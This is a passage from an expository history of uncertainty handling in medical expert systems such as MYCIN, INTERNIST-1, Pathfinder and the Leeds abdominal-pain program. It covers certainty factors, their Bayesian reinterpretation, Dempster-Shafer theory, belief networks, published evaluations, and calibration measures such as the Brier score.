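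If two findings are conditionally independent, given the hypothesis and also given its negation, their likelihood ratios multiply. MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules, x + y(1 - x), contains a multiplication as well, because it equals 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y). The quantity that multiplies is 1 - CF. The two calculations therefore agree if 1 - CF equals 1/L. For opposing evidence, the quantity that multiplies is 1 + CF, which has to equal L. This gives

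CF = (L - 1) / L, if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1, if L is less than 1

The new definition also covers conflicting evidence. If one rule supports a hypothesis with certainty factor x and a weaker one opposes it with -y, the combined likelihood ratio is (1 - y) / (1 - x), which the first line of the definition converts to a certainty factor of (x - y) / (1 - y). This is van Melle's revised formula, which therefore agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem. In the example with two test results, the likelihood ratios are 3.33 and .5, and the probability rises from 40 to about 53 percent whichever result comes first.

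Heckerman proved that an unlimited number of other definitions would also satisfy the requirements in the 1975 paper, all of them likelihood ratios on different scales. The one Heckerman tried first was (L - 1) / (L + 1), which leads to a combining formula whose results are usually close to MYCIN's. The same certainty factor of .7 can therefore lead to very different probabilities:

| Prior probability | After a CF of .7, original definition | After a CF of .7, (L - 1) / L | After a CF of .7, (L - 1) / (L + 1) |
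|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% | 85% | 77% | 85% |

The disagreement is greatest for rare conditions. If a doctor sees .7 beside a disease that affects 1 patient in 100, the probability could be 70 percent or 3 percent. The repair shows only what the numbers would have to mean for MYCIN's arithmetic to be right. It can't determine which probability is correct, because the specialists who supplied the numbers had none of these formulas in mind.

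For future systems, Heckerman suggested asking the specialist a more precise question: if the hypothesis starts at 50 percent, how probable is it after the finding? Under the (L - 1) / (L + 1) version, an answer of 85 percent gives a certainty factor of .7.

### Belief mistaken for belief update

*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 1986) traced much of the trouble with certainty factors to a confusion between how probable something is and how much a piece of evidence changes that probability. MYCIN's builders defined the certainty factor as an update and combined the numbers as updates. But they also wrote that a certainty factor is close to the posterior probability when the prior is small, and the numbers they obtained from specialists were really beliefs rather than updates.

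Horvitz and Heckerman showed that treating a certainty factor as both a change in belief and a posterior probability leads to an absurd result. MYCIN assumes that a rule's certainty factor stays the same whatever else the doctor knows about the patient. If that number is also the posterior probability, then a rule that assigns streptococcus a certainty factor of .7 leaves its probability at 70 percent, whether the earlier findings pointed to streptococcus strongly or hardly at all.

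INTERNIST-1 had a similar problem. Its builders collected evoking strengths as degrees of belief, but the program added them up as if they were changes in belief. A degree of belief already reflects how common the disease is, so the program could count a common disease's prevalence in its favor again with every finding.

Philosophers had made the same mistake. Rudolf Carnap used "degree of confirmation" for both ideas in a 1950 book on probability. Karl Popper objected, and Carnap apologized in the second edition. A clear measure of updates had existed since 1878, when Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. He called it the "weight of evidence" because independent pieces of evidence can be added like weights on a scale.

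An example in Heckerman's later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, shows how far the two quantities can diverge. Mr. Holmes gets a call from Dr. Watson, a neighbor and practical joker, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Mrs. Gibbons, a more reliable neighbor, then reports the same thing. The rules assign a certainty factor of .5 to an alarm given Watson's call, .9 to an alarm given Gibbons's call, and .99 to a burglary given an alarm. MYCIN's method combines the first two into .95 and multiplies that by .99, giving a certainty factor of .94 for a burglary.

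Heckerman also gives probabilities for the story. A burglary has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and by these figures the two calls raise it to about 16 in 10,000. This is consistent with the certainty factor of .94, because the calls are about 16 times as probable if there has been a burglary as if there has not, and 1 - 1/16 is .94. But most people who saw "burglary (.94)" would assume that a break-in was almost certain.

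This also explains why Heckerman's repair can't fix Adams's ranking problem. Even a correct measure of updates ranks hypotheses by the size of the update rather than by their final probability. With (L - 1) / L, the hypothesis that rises from 80 to 90 percent gets .56, and the one that rises from 20 to 80 percent gets .94.

### Counting the same evidence twice

MYCIN's combining formula treats every rule as separate evidence. Suppose two specialists each write a .7 rule about the same laboratory result, but word it differently. When both rules apply, the program reports .91, although the second rule adds no information. Under the repaired definition, the laboratory result should raise a prior probability of 10 percent to 27 percent, but a certainty factor of .91 raises it to 55 percent.

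Weak clues can build up in the same way. If ten rules, each with a certainty factor of .1, all reflect a single underlying fact, the correct value is still .1, not the .65 that MYCIN calculates. Whether .65 is too high depends on how the clues are related, and MYCIN has no information about that.

Heckerman's overview uses Max Henrion's example of the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl. Radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths. Three reports are much more convincing than one, until the reader learns that all three relied on the same telephone interview. The certainty-factor model gives the same answer in both cases. It can also make the opposite error, giving too little weight to findings that seldom occur together.

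A doctor who typed HOW could look for repetition among the rules behind a conclusion, but the total gave no sign of it.

### Why uncertain rules do not stand alone

MYCIN's builders wanted rules that a specialist could write and check one at a time. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1988) distinguishes two senses in which rules can be independent. In the first, a programmer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, which MYCIN allowed. In the second, a rule remains valid whatever other rules and facts the program has. The rule that parallel lines do not meet is independent in this second sense, but uncertain rules rarely are.

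Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, used jelly beans to show that a rule may have no single correct certainty factor, because the correct value can depend on earlier evidence. One jar holds a black bean and a white one, a second holds two white beans and a third holds two black ones. You pick a jar at random, draw a bean, put it back and draw again from the same jar. If the first bean is black, the chance that you have the mixed jar is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. If you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar, so the same rule should have a certainty factor of 1.

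The problem arises whenever there are three or more mutually exclusive possibilities and several pieces of evidence about them. "Not the mixed jar" combines two very different jars, and each draw changes how likely each of them is. Draws that are independent given each jar are therefore not independent given "not the mixed jar", but MYCIN's formula requires them to be. In this respect the formula assumes more than the Leeds program did, which required independence only within each diagnosis. MYCIN was choosing among about 120 organisms, so its main task violated the formula's independence assumption.

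A second problem arises when a finding has more than one possible cause. Suppose Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm and then hears a radio report of one. The news makes it more likely that the alarm really is ringing but less likely that there has been a burglary, because the earthquake explains the noise. A program with the rules "if earthquake, then alarm" and "if alarm, then burglary" would treat the news as evidence for a burglary. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, because that rule would also apply when nobody had reported an alarm and the earthquake had no bearing on burglary.

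Doctors reason this way constantly, since one diagnosis often explains a symptom and makes others less necessary. Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, measured the effect of leaving this reasoning out of a program. They took 20 difficult published cases, many of them patients with several diseases, and tested three methods using a knowledge base of about 600 diseases. One method was mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's combining formula. Another, the noisy-OR model, could lower the probability of one disease when another explained the finding. The third assumed that each patient had exactly one disease.

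In the first case, a patient with four disorders, the MYCIN-like method gave probabilities above 50 percent to 43 of the 50 leading diseases. The noisy-OR model did so for five, and the single-disease method for none. Across the 20 cases, the MYCIN-like method's probabilities tended to be much too high, and the single-disease method's were much too low.

The comparison somewhat favored the noisy-OR model, because the researchers derived the other methods' probabilities from it. The noisy-OR model also made serious mistakes, ranking the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. But all three methods started from the same medical judgments, so the differences came from their assumptions. A doctor who saw only the percentages could not have known which assumptions had produced them.

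### The defense of probability and the replies

Some critics wanted to abandon alternatives to probability altogether. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the many new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary because probability was enough. *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Lindley, 1987) claimed, as a challenge, that probability could do anything an alternative method could do, and do it better.

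The strongest theoretical support for using probability came from a proof by the physicist Richard Cox, which Heckerman summarizes. The proof assumes that a single number represents how strongly someone believes a statement, that the belief in "x and y" depends only on the belief in y and the belief in x given y, and that the belief in "not x" depends only on the belief in x. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the numbers have to follow the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. Anyone who rejects probability therefore has to reject one of the assumptions. But the proof doesn't determine which number to start from, so a person can follow every rule of probability and still be badly wrong about a patient.

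MYCIN's builders mainly answered that the program's advice compared well with that of specialists and that its numbers were practical to collect. That is a reasonable defense of the program as a way to choose drugs. It is a much weaker defense of the numbers on the screen, since a drug that covers several organisms can be the right choice even when those numbers are wrong. Shortliffe himself later set out the model's theoretical and practical limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, a paper he wrote with Heckerman.

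Some evidence also suggests that MYCIN's formula resembles the way people think. *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* reports a 1989 experiment by Shultz and colleagues, who taught people two rules with the same conclusion and asked how certain the conclusion was. Of five formulas, MYCIN's and Heckerman's (L - 1) / (L + 1) version tied for the best fit to the answers. Such a resemblance may have made MYCIN's results feel natural to its users, but it may also make people slow to notice when the program counts the same evidence twice.

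Shortliffe was also interested in a more ambitious alternative, the Dempster-Shafer theory, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, by Gordon and Shortliffe, explains it with a patient whose jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Suppose a finding supports liver disease, either hepatitis or cirrhosis, to a degree of .6. In probability theory, the other .4 has to go to gallstones and cancer. In the Dempster-Shafer theory, it stays uncommitted among all four causes. This would have satisfied the specialist who refused to accept that .7 for streptococcus meant .3 against it.

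Dempster-Shafer theory gives each hypothesis two numbers. The lower one is how far the evidence supports the hypothesis, and the upper one is 1 minus how far the evidence supports its negation. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1. If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* at .8 and another opposes it at .8, MYCIN's formula gives 0, the same as with no evidence, while the Dempster-Shafer interval is .44 to .56. A doctor could see from this interval that there is substantial evidence on both sides, which might be a good reason to order another test.

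The theory also suited evidence about groups of organisms. Gordon and Shortliffe admitted that some of MYCIN's rules had listed members of a bacterial family with different certainty factors "based more on guesswork than on solid data", when the evidence supported only the family as a whole. A doctor who saw different numbers beside two related bacteria could easily have assumed the difference was meaningful.

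But the team had not built the theory into MYCIN, and reasoning about groups would have made the computation grow exponentially. The theory didn't solve double counting either. Its formula for combining two rules that support the same organism is identical to MYCIN's, so two copies of a .7 rule still give .91.

### Belief networks

Belief networks met most of these objections within probability theory. A belief network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies from which a program computes probabilities. Its builder draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. In Holmes's network, burglary and earthquake both have arrows to the alarm, the alarm has arrows to the two telephone calls, and the earthquake has an arrow to the radio report. The builder also makes an assumption by leaving an arrow out. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's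 call because, once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, knowing whether there was a burglary doesn't help him predict whether Watson would phone.

The builder then supplies a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Holmes's six yes-or-no variables need 12 numbers, compared with 63 if any of them could depend on any combination of the others. With Heckerman's figures, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from .01 to .16 percent, and the radio report lowers it to about .06 percent. If nobody had called, the report would have left it at .01 percent. The program needs no special rule to make the report's effect depend on the calls, because this follows from the structure of the network.

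Belief networks keep the prior probability separate from the evidence, so the result is clearly a belief. They can also represent a shared source. In the Chernobyl example, the builder would draw arrows from the telephone interview to all three news reports, and the second and third reports would add little. The builder still has to know about the interview, because a network without those arrows would count the same evidence three times, as MYCIN did.

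For MYCIN's rules, experts had to estimate how strongly a symptom suggested a disease, but doctors generally find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. The second figure is also more stable, because it doesn't change when the disease becomes more common.

The drawback of using probabilities was the amount of work. Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani wanted to extend Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, to more than 60 diseases and 100 features. Even if they treated every feature as independent, they would have needed almost 10,000 probabilities. Heckerman reduced the work by letting Nathwani compare two diseases at a time and give one set of figures for all the diseases that a feature did not distinguish. Probabilistic models could also be slow to run. In the 20-case comparison, the noisy-OR model took up to three hours per case, while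 each of the simpler methods took less than a second.

Lucas argued in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks* that structures similar to certainty factors survive inside the Bayesian networks that replaced them. The noisy-OR model is the clearest example. If one disease causes a fever in 40 percent of patients and another in 70 percent, a patient with both avoids fever only if neither disease causes it. The probability of a fever is 1 - .6 × .3 = .82. MYCIN would combine .4 and .7 with the same formula, but in the noisy-OR model the calculation goes from causes to effect, and each number is a frequency that a researcher can check in patient records.

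Belief networks left open what to show the doctor. A probability of 50 percent can mean that the program knows almost nothing or that it has strong evidence on both sides. A Dempster-Shafer interval would distinguish these cases, but the probability alone does not. The probability also depends on a prior that may not suit the doctor's hospital. Heckerman therefore saw a continuing use for updates. A program could show how much each finding had changed the probability, as a system for stomach complaints in Glasgow already did with weights of evidence. When doctors were unsure of an answer they entered, they could type how probable it had seemed before and after they spoke to the patient, and the program could calculate the update. But displaying both beliefs and updates gives the doctor two kinds of number, and the mathematics can't show whether doctors would confuse them.

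## Performance and sensitivity tests: whether the numbers affected the advice

MYCIN's builders defended certainty factors by pointing to the quality of the program's advice, which they had tested three times. In each of the first two tests, specialists reviewed its advice for 15 patients with bloodstream infections, and a majority of the specialists approved it in about 75 percent of cases. The team had hoped for 90 percent. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the project's history, explains why the result was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have held it to a stricter standard, and nobody knew how well human experts would have scored.

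### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third test, which dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten varied and difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment that the hospital's doctors had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

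Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, as an acceptable alternative, or as unacceptable. They did not know who had written the prescriptions or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
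|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student who reanalyzed the data, found that 37 of the 800 ratings, almost four per prescriber, were inconsistent. Some judges, for example, had rejected a prescription identical to their own or rated the same treatment differently for two prescribers. A lead of two ratings therefore means little, but the results do support the more modest claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the faculty.

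The judges also often disagreed with one another. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight judges were on the same side. Two judges chosen at random agreed about a prescription 59 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced agreement about 50 percent of the time, given that 428 of their 800 ratings were acceptances. Letsinger tested whether a few confusing cases, differences in strictness or rival schools of thought explained the disagreement, but none accounted for much of it. He also scored each judge's own recommendations by the other judges' ratings. The judges averaged 70 percent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN.

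MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone in the three cases where its advice did not win a majority of the judges. In one of these cases, four judges made the same choice, while the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. In the other two, most judges preferred a combination of drugs. These disagreements may have been partly about how sure anyone could be of the organism at that stage. But the judges saw only drugs and doses, not certainty factors, so they could not judge whether those factors were too high.

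### Approximate and exact certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan had tested the numbers more directly in their 1975 paper, using simulated data on several hundred patients. Because they knew the underlying probabilities, they could calculate the exact certainty factor from its definition and compare it with the approximation from MYCIN's formulas. The two were fairly close in most cases. They differed most when the findings were strongly related to each other given the hypothesis, a condition that also causes errors in programs like the Leeds one.

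A later analysis of the same data was less favorable. Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, fitted a straight line to the results and found that MYCIN's response to evidence was only about 51 percent of the correct amount. The line explained 74 percent of the variation, so the approximation followed the right answer reasonably well. Halving every value leaves their order unchanged, so the error matters little to a program choosing between organisms but a great deal to a doctor who takes the number literally.

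Wise suspected that the main cause was MYCIN's reliance on the weakest condition in each rule, which usually made it underestimate the combined effect of the evidence. The formula for combining separate rules tended to overestimate it, so the two errors partly canceled.

### Rounding the numbers

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the precise values of the certainty factors mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports their experiment, which used the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation. They rounded each rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale, reran the cases, and checked whether the program listed the same organisms and recommended the same drugs. Five intervals, for example, allowed only the values 0, .2, .4, .6, .8 and 1, and two intervals allowed only 0, .5 and 1. They rounded negative values the same way and did not change the combining formula.

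| Intervals | Largest possible change to a rule | Same organisms | Different organisms | Different organisms and therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .05 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | .10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | .125 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | .17 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | .25 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also included in the column before it. With two intervals, nine of the ten organism lists changed, but only three of those changes led to a different treatment.

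The builders gave several reasons for this stability. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a rule's conditions were often certain, so errors had little chance to compound. If every number in a chain of five is 10 percent too high, the product is 61 percent too high, but a single step is off by only 10 percent. Most conclusions also came from a single rule, so the program used its combining formula for only a few key questions. Finally, one drug often works against many organisms, so adding an organism to the list or removing one doesn't change the prescription if the same drug covers the new list.

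The last reason depends on the task, because a drug that treats several organisms could not have made up for a mistake if the program had to name just one. The builders conceded that there would then have been reason to doubt whether the certainty factor could pick out a single best diagnosis.

The experiment also bears on Victor Yu's claim to Clancey, in the 1976 argument about Yu's small values, that the meningitis rules were certainly sensitive to changes in their numbers. With four intervals, a rule at .1 rounds to 0 and has no effect, while a rule at .15 rounds to .25 and passes the threshold on its own. This destroys the scale on which Yu's clues were supposed to add up, yet eight of the ten organism lists stayed the same. In six of the ten cases the laboratory had seen no organisms under the microscope, so the program had to rely on clinical clues of the kind Yu's rules recorded. Ten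 cases can't settle the matter, but they give little support to his claim.

The builders went too far when they concluded that the program could tolerate changes of .2 either way in its numbers. Rounding to five intervals moves a number by at most .1 and leaves the two most common values, .2 and .8, unchanged. Rounding to three intervals moved numbers by at most .17, yet half of the organism lists changed. With two intervals, the common values became 0 and 1, so the program ignored many weak rules and treated many strong ones as certain.

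### Why good advice does not validate the numbers

The builders took the experiment as evidence that the details of the certainty factors mattered less than the content of the rules. This conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens their defense of the numbers. If MYCIN would have prescribed nearly the same drugs with much rougher values, its good advice is hardly evidence for or against the accuracy of the original ones. The advice was good mainly because of the medical knowledge in the rules, which determined what the program asked and which organisms it considered.

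The fact that rounding rarely changed the advice doesn't show that the numbers were wrong, either. Rounding a weather forecaster's 72 percent to 70 percent would rarely change anyone's plans, even if 72 percent was exactly right. A forecaster's percentages can be checked against the forecaster's record, but neither the blinded evaluation nor the rounding experiment checked MYCIN's numbers that way.

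The program needed to distinguish several strengths of evidence, since the organism lists changed in nine of the ten cases when only three values were available. About five levels were enough to preserve the treatment in all ten. The experiment therefore supports distinguishing strong evidence from weak, but not a value of .70 from one of .75.

Rounding would have changed what a user saw on the screen much more than it changed the patient's treatment. Suppose three rules at .4 support an organism, which MYCIN combines into .78. If the rules are rounded to four intervals, each becomes .5 and the total is .88. With three intervals, each becomes .33 and the total is .70. The displayed number differs by 18 points between the two roundings, though the organism may stay on the list and the prescription may stay the same. The wording could change too. The rule behind question 35 in the sample consultation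 gave E. coli a .75, which MYCIN would have displayed as "suggestive evidence". Rounding to five intervals makes it .8, or "strongly suggestive evidence".

A doctor could therefore have had good reason to follow MYCIN's prescription but little reason to rely on the difference between the numbers .74 and .70 beside two organisms. The evaluation supported trust in the prescriptions but did not test whether doctors could rely on such differences.

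### When the choice of method mattered

Wise and Henrion (1985) reported in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* that many researchers had drawn a broader conclusion, that it made little difference which method a program used to handle uncertainty. They could find no experiments testing this belief. They compared several methods on a simple rule, "if A and B, then C", using the maximum entropy method as their standard. This method finds the probabilities that fit the given information while assuming as little else as possible.

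The methods gave similar answers when A and B were both probable, but could differ sharply when they were not. If the evidence had lowered the probability of A, MYCIN's formulas multiplied a negative certainty factor by the strength of the rule, so strengthening the rule could make C less probable. The real program would have avoided this error because it ignored any rule whose condition had a certainty factor of .2 or below, a threshold that had looked arbitrary in 1976.

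Wise's later experiments covered small sets of up to 12 rules. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with the standard, and 0 meant no better than random guessing. MYCIN's average scores ranged from .52 to nearly 1, depending on how the rules were arranged. Its lowest score came from a set in which several rules affected the same conclusion. Wise also tried to fix one of MYCIN's flaws by letting a rule count against its conclusion when its conditions were probably false. The modified version did much better on that set but scored as low as .01 on others, because errors in the original version had been canceling each other out. Good results from the original version therefore did not show that each of its steps was sound.

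The numbers for the rules in these comparisons were calculated, whereas Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989) had people supply them in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*. Sixty volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure until about 85 percent of their diagnoses were correct. Each then built a small expert system using one of six methods of handling uncertainty, adjusted it until satisfied, and ran it on 30 test cases. One of the methods was EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without its medical rules.

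| Method | Correct when both readings agreed | Correct when one was normal and one high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Probability, assuming independence | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

All six methods did well when the evidence was consistent. When the readings conflicted, the machine was faulty only 20 percent of the time, but the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems usually answered "malfunction". During training, their builders had made this mistake no more often than the other volunteers. Vaughan and colleagues traced the systems' errors to the numbers in the rules, which were too high for mixed evidence.

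The design of the task suggests how this could happen. If only the pressure was known and it was high, a malfunction was 69 percent probable, because high pressure usually came with high temperature. A volunteer who wrote a strong rule for high pressure was therefore right when only the pressure was known, but wrong when the temperature was known to be normal. A test with only consistent cases would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

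The same question arose with Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases. Its developers first used a method inspired by the Dempster-Shafer theory, then secretly switched to Bayes' theorem while their expert, Nathwani, was testing cases. After a few cases, he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Heckerman (1988) then compared the methods formally in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*.

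The test compared three methods that started from the same probabilities. Simple Bayes worked like the Leeds program. The odds-likelihood method added the independence assumption behind MYCIN's combining formula. The third, the original method, used MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence. The test did not include MYCIN itself. A pathology resident recorded the features of lymph node samples from 24 patients. Nathwani gave his own probabilities for the diseases and rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10.

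Heckerman also measured the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani had estimated how bad it would be for a patient with each disease to receive each possible diagnosis, so confusing two diseases with the same treatment counted as no harm, while missing a curable cancer counted as great harm.

| Method | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Expert's rating | Average loss from diagnostic error |
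|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 8.52 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 7.33 | 831 micromorts |
| Dempster-Shafer-inspired | 12 | 0.03 | 10,587 micromorts |

The third method's extra loss is equivalent to about a 1 in 100 chance of death, probably because the method could not count evidence against a disease. Even a finding that ruled a disease out left that disease's score unchanged. The test relied on one expert, who had also supplied the program's knowledge, but the difference was too large to dismiss as the expert's personal taste.

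A single number could also change the advice. Under Bayes' theorem, if a finding has a probability of zero given a disease, observing it rules out that disease permanently, however strong the other evidence is. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, a short summary of tests on the program, attributes misdiagnoses in 10 percent of cases to erroneous zeros. Rounding .05 down to 0 is therefore much riskier in such a program than rounding .75 up to .8.

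The first two methods show most clearly why advice and stated confidence need separate tests. They did equally well on diagnosis. Nathwani generally preferred the probabilities from simple Bayes, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak (a significance level of .07). The odds-likelihood method tended to spread probability more evenly among the diseases. Heckerman illustrates this with three equally common diseases that produce a finding in 80, 60 and 20 percent of patients. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95 percent, while the odds-likelihood method gives it 57 percent. Both methods put the same disease first, but a doctor might start treatment at 95 percent and order another test at 57 percent.

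## Outcome records: whether stated confidence matched accuracy

In Heckerman's example, one method gave a figure of 95 percent for a disease and the other gave 57 percent. Only a count of final diagnoses can show which figure a doctor should believe. The Leeds group kept a record close to such a count, and researchers have since made similar counts for many language models.

### Measuring calibration

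Suppose a program makes 100 diagnoses and states its confidence in each one as 90, 70 or 50 percent. The figures are invented.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size: .5 × .10 + .3 × .20 + .2 × .10 = .13. On average, the program's confidence is 13 points away from its success rate. Every gap in this table comes from overconfidence, but an underconfident program could also score .13 because the measure ignores direction. The result also depends on how the researcher draws the groups, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a group.

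The Brier score can be calculated without grouping the diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the researcher takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the diagnosis was correct or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Lower scores are better, so a diagnosis stated at 90 percent scores .01 if it is correct and .81 if it is wrong. The average for the whole table is .222. A program gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually calculated. If it calculates 70 percent, its expected score by that estimate is .21 if it reports 70 percent, but .25 if it reports either 50 or 90. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

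The invented program ranks its diagnoses fairly well, since those it gives 90 percent are correct twice as often as those it gives 50 percent. But a doctor who took any of its numbers literally would expect too many correct diagnoses. Even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose half of a program's diagnoses are wrong, and it gives 99 percent to every correct one and 90 percent to every wrong one. It ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident. Conversely, a program that states 63 percent for all 100 diagnoses, the overall success rate in the table, has a calibration error of 0 but doesn't help a doctor choose which diagnoses to double-check. Its Brier score is .233, slightly worse than the first program's, because the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration.

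Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. With a long enough record, someone can relabel the 90s as 80, the 70s as 50 and the 50s as 40, which lowers the Brier score to .203. Relabeling can't help a program whose numbers don't separate right answers from wrong ones. As *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) points out, researchers use "calibration" both for confidence that matches accuracy and for confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, so a claim that a model is "well calibrated" may mean only that it tends to be more confident when it is right.

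### The Leeds program's record

In 1971 de Dombal's group tested the Leeds program on 304 patients who came to the Leeds General Infirmary with sudden abdominal pain. The group entered the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, recorded at the first examination, and did not show the treating doctors the program's output. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. About half of the patients had pain with no apparent cause, and many of them simply recovered.

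The program's leading diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 242, or 79.6 percent, even though that doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Registrars were correct for 77 percent. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with unexplained pain, while the senior doctors did so 27 times.

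Ten of the program's 25 failures were cases it could not have gotten right. In two, the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter. The other eight patients had conditions not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so any percentage it gave them was for a disease they did not have. Those eight were almost 3 percent of all the patients, so no program limited to this list could justify an average confidence above about 97 percent.

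The group published one figure about the percentages themselves, an average of 84.7 percent for the diagnosis that proved correct. The leading diagnosis always had at least as high a percentage as the correct one, so the program's average confidence in its leading diagnosis was between about 85 and 100 percent. Since that diagnosis was correct 92 percent of the time, the program was overconfident by at most about 8 points on average, and it may have been slightly underconfident. This is a good result, but it covers only the average. The program could, for example, have been underconfident when it gave 60 percent and overconfident when it gave 99 percent, with the errors canceling out.

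The 84.7 percent average doesn't establish the group's further conclusion that when the program was wrong, the correct diagnosis was usually its second choice. The average would be the same if the program had given about 92 percent to the correct diagnosis in its 279 successes and zero in its 25 failures.

A doctor could have learned more from how often a particular diagnosis was correct. When the program ranked unexplained pain first, it was correct 136 times out of 137, so that diagnosis deserved trust whatever percentage appeared beside it. A few years later, *The measurement of performance in probabilistic diagnosis. II* (Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard, 1978) examined whether such exact percentages could be trusted.

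Any such record also depends on which patients it includes. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients at the same hospital but excluded 341 who turned out to have had pain for more than a week, pain from some other identifiable condition, or no pain at all. A doctor seeing patients as they arrive doesn't yet know which ones would be excluded, and results for the remaining 1,196 can't show how reliable the percentages are for those patients.

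Accuracy can also fall when a program moves to a new hospital. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for abdominal pain that used Bayes' theorem on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was correct in 48 to 59 percent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for the doctors. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. If a program's average confidence stays near 85 percent while its accuracy drops to 55, it becomes overconfident by 30 points without anyone having changed a number in it. (The eight-center trial by Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, addressed a separate question, how doctors performed before and after they had such a system.)

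### Scores that convert to probabilities, and scores that do not

A program can show its reasoning and still produce a number that can be checked against outcomes. GLADYS, a program from Glasgow, dealt with dyspepsia, a broad term for lasting stomach and digestive complaints. Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues describe it in *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)* (1988) as the product of a long collaboration to improve diagnosis and treatment. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones had set out the approach, which uses Peirce's weights of evidence, in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984).

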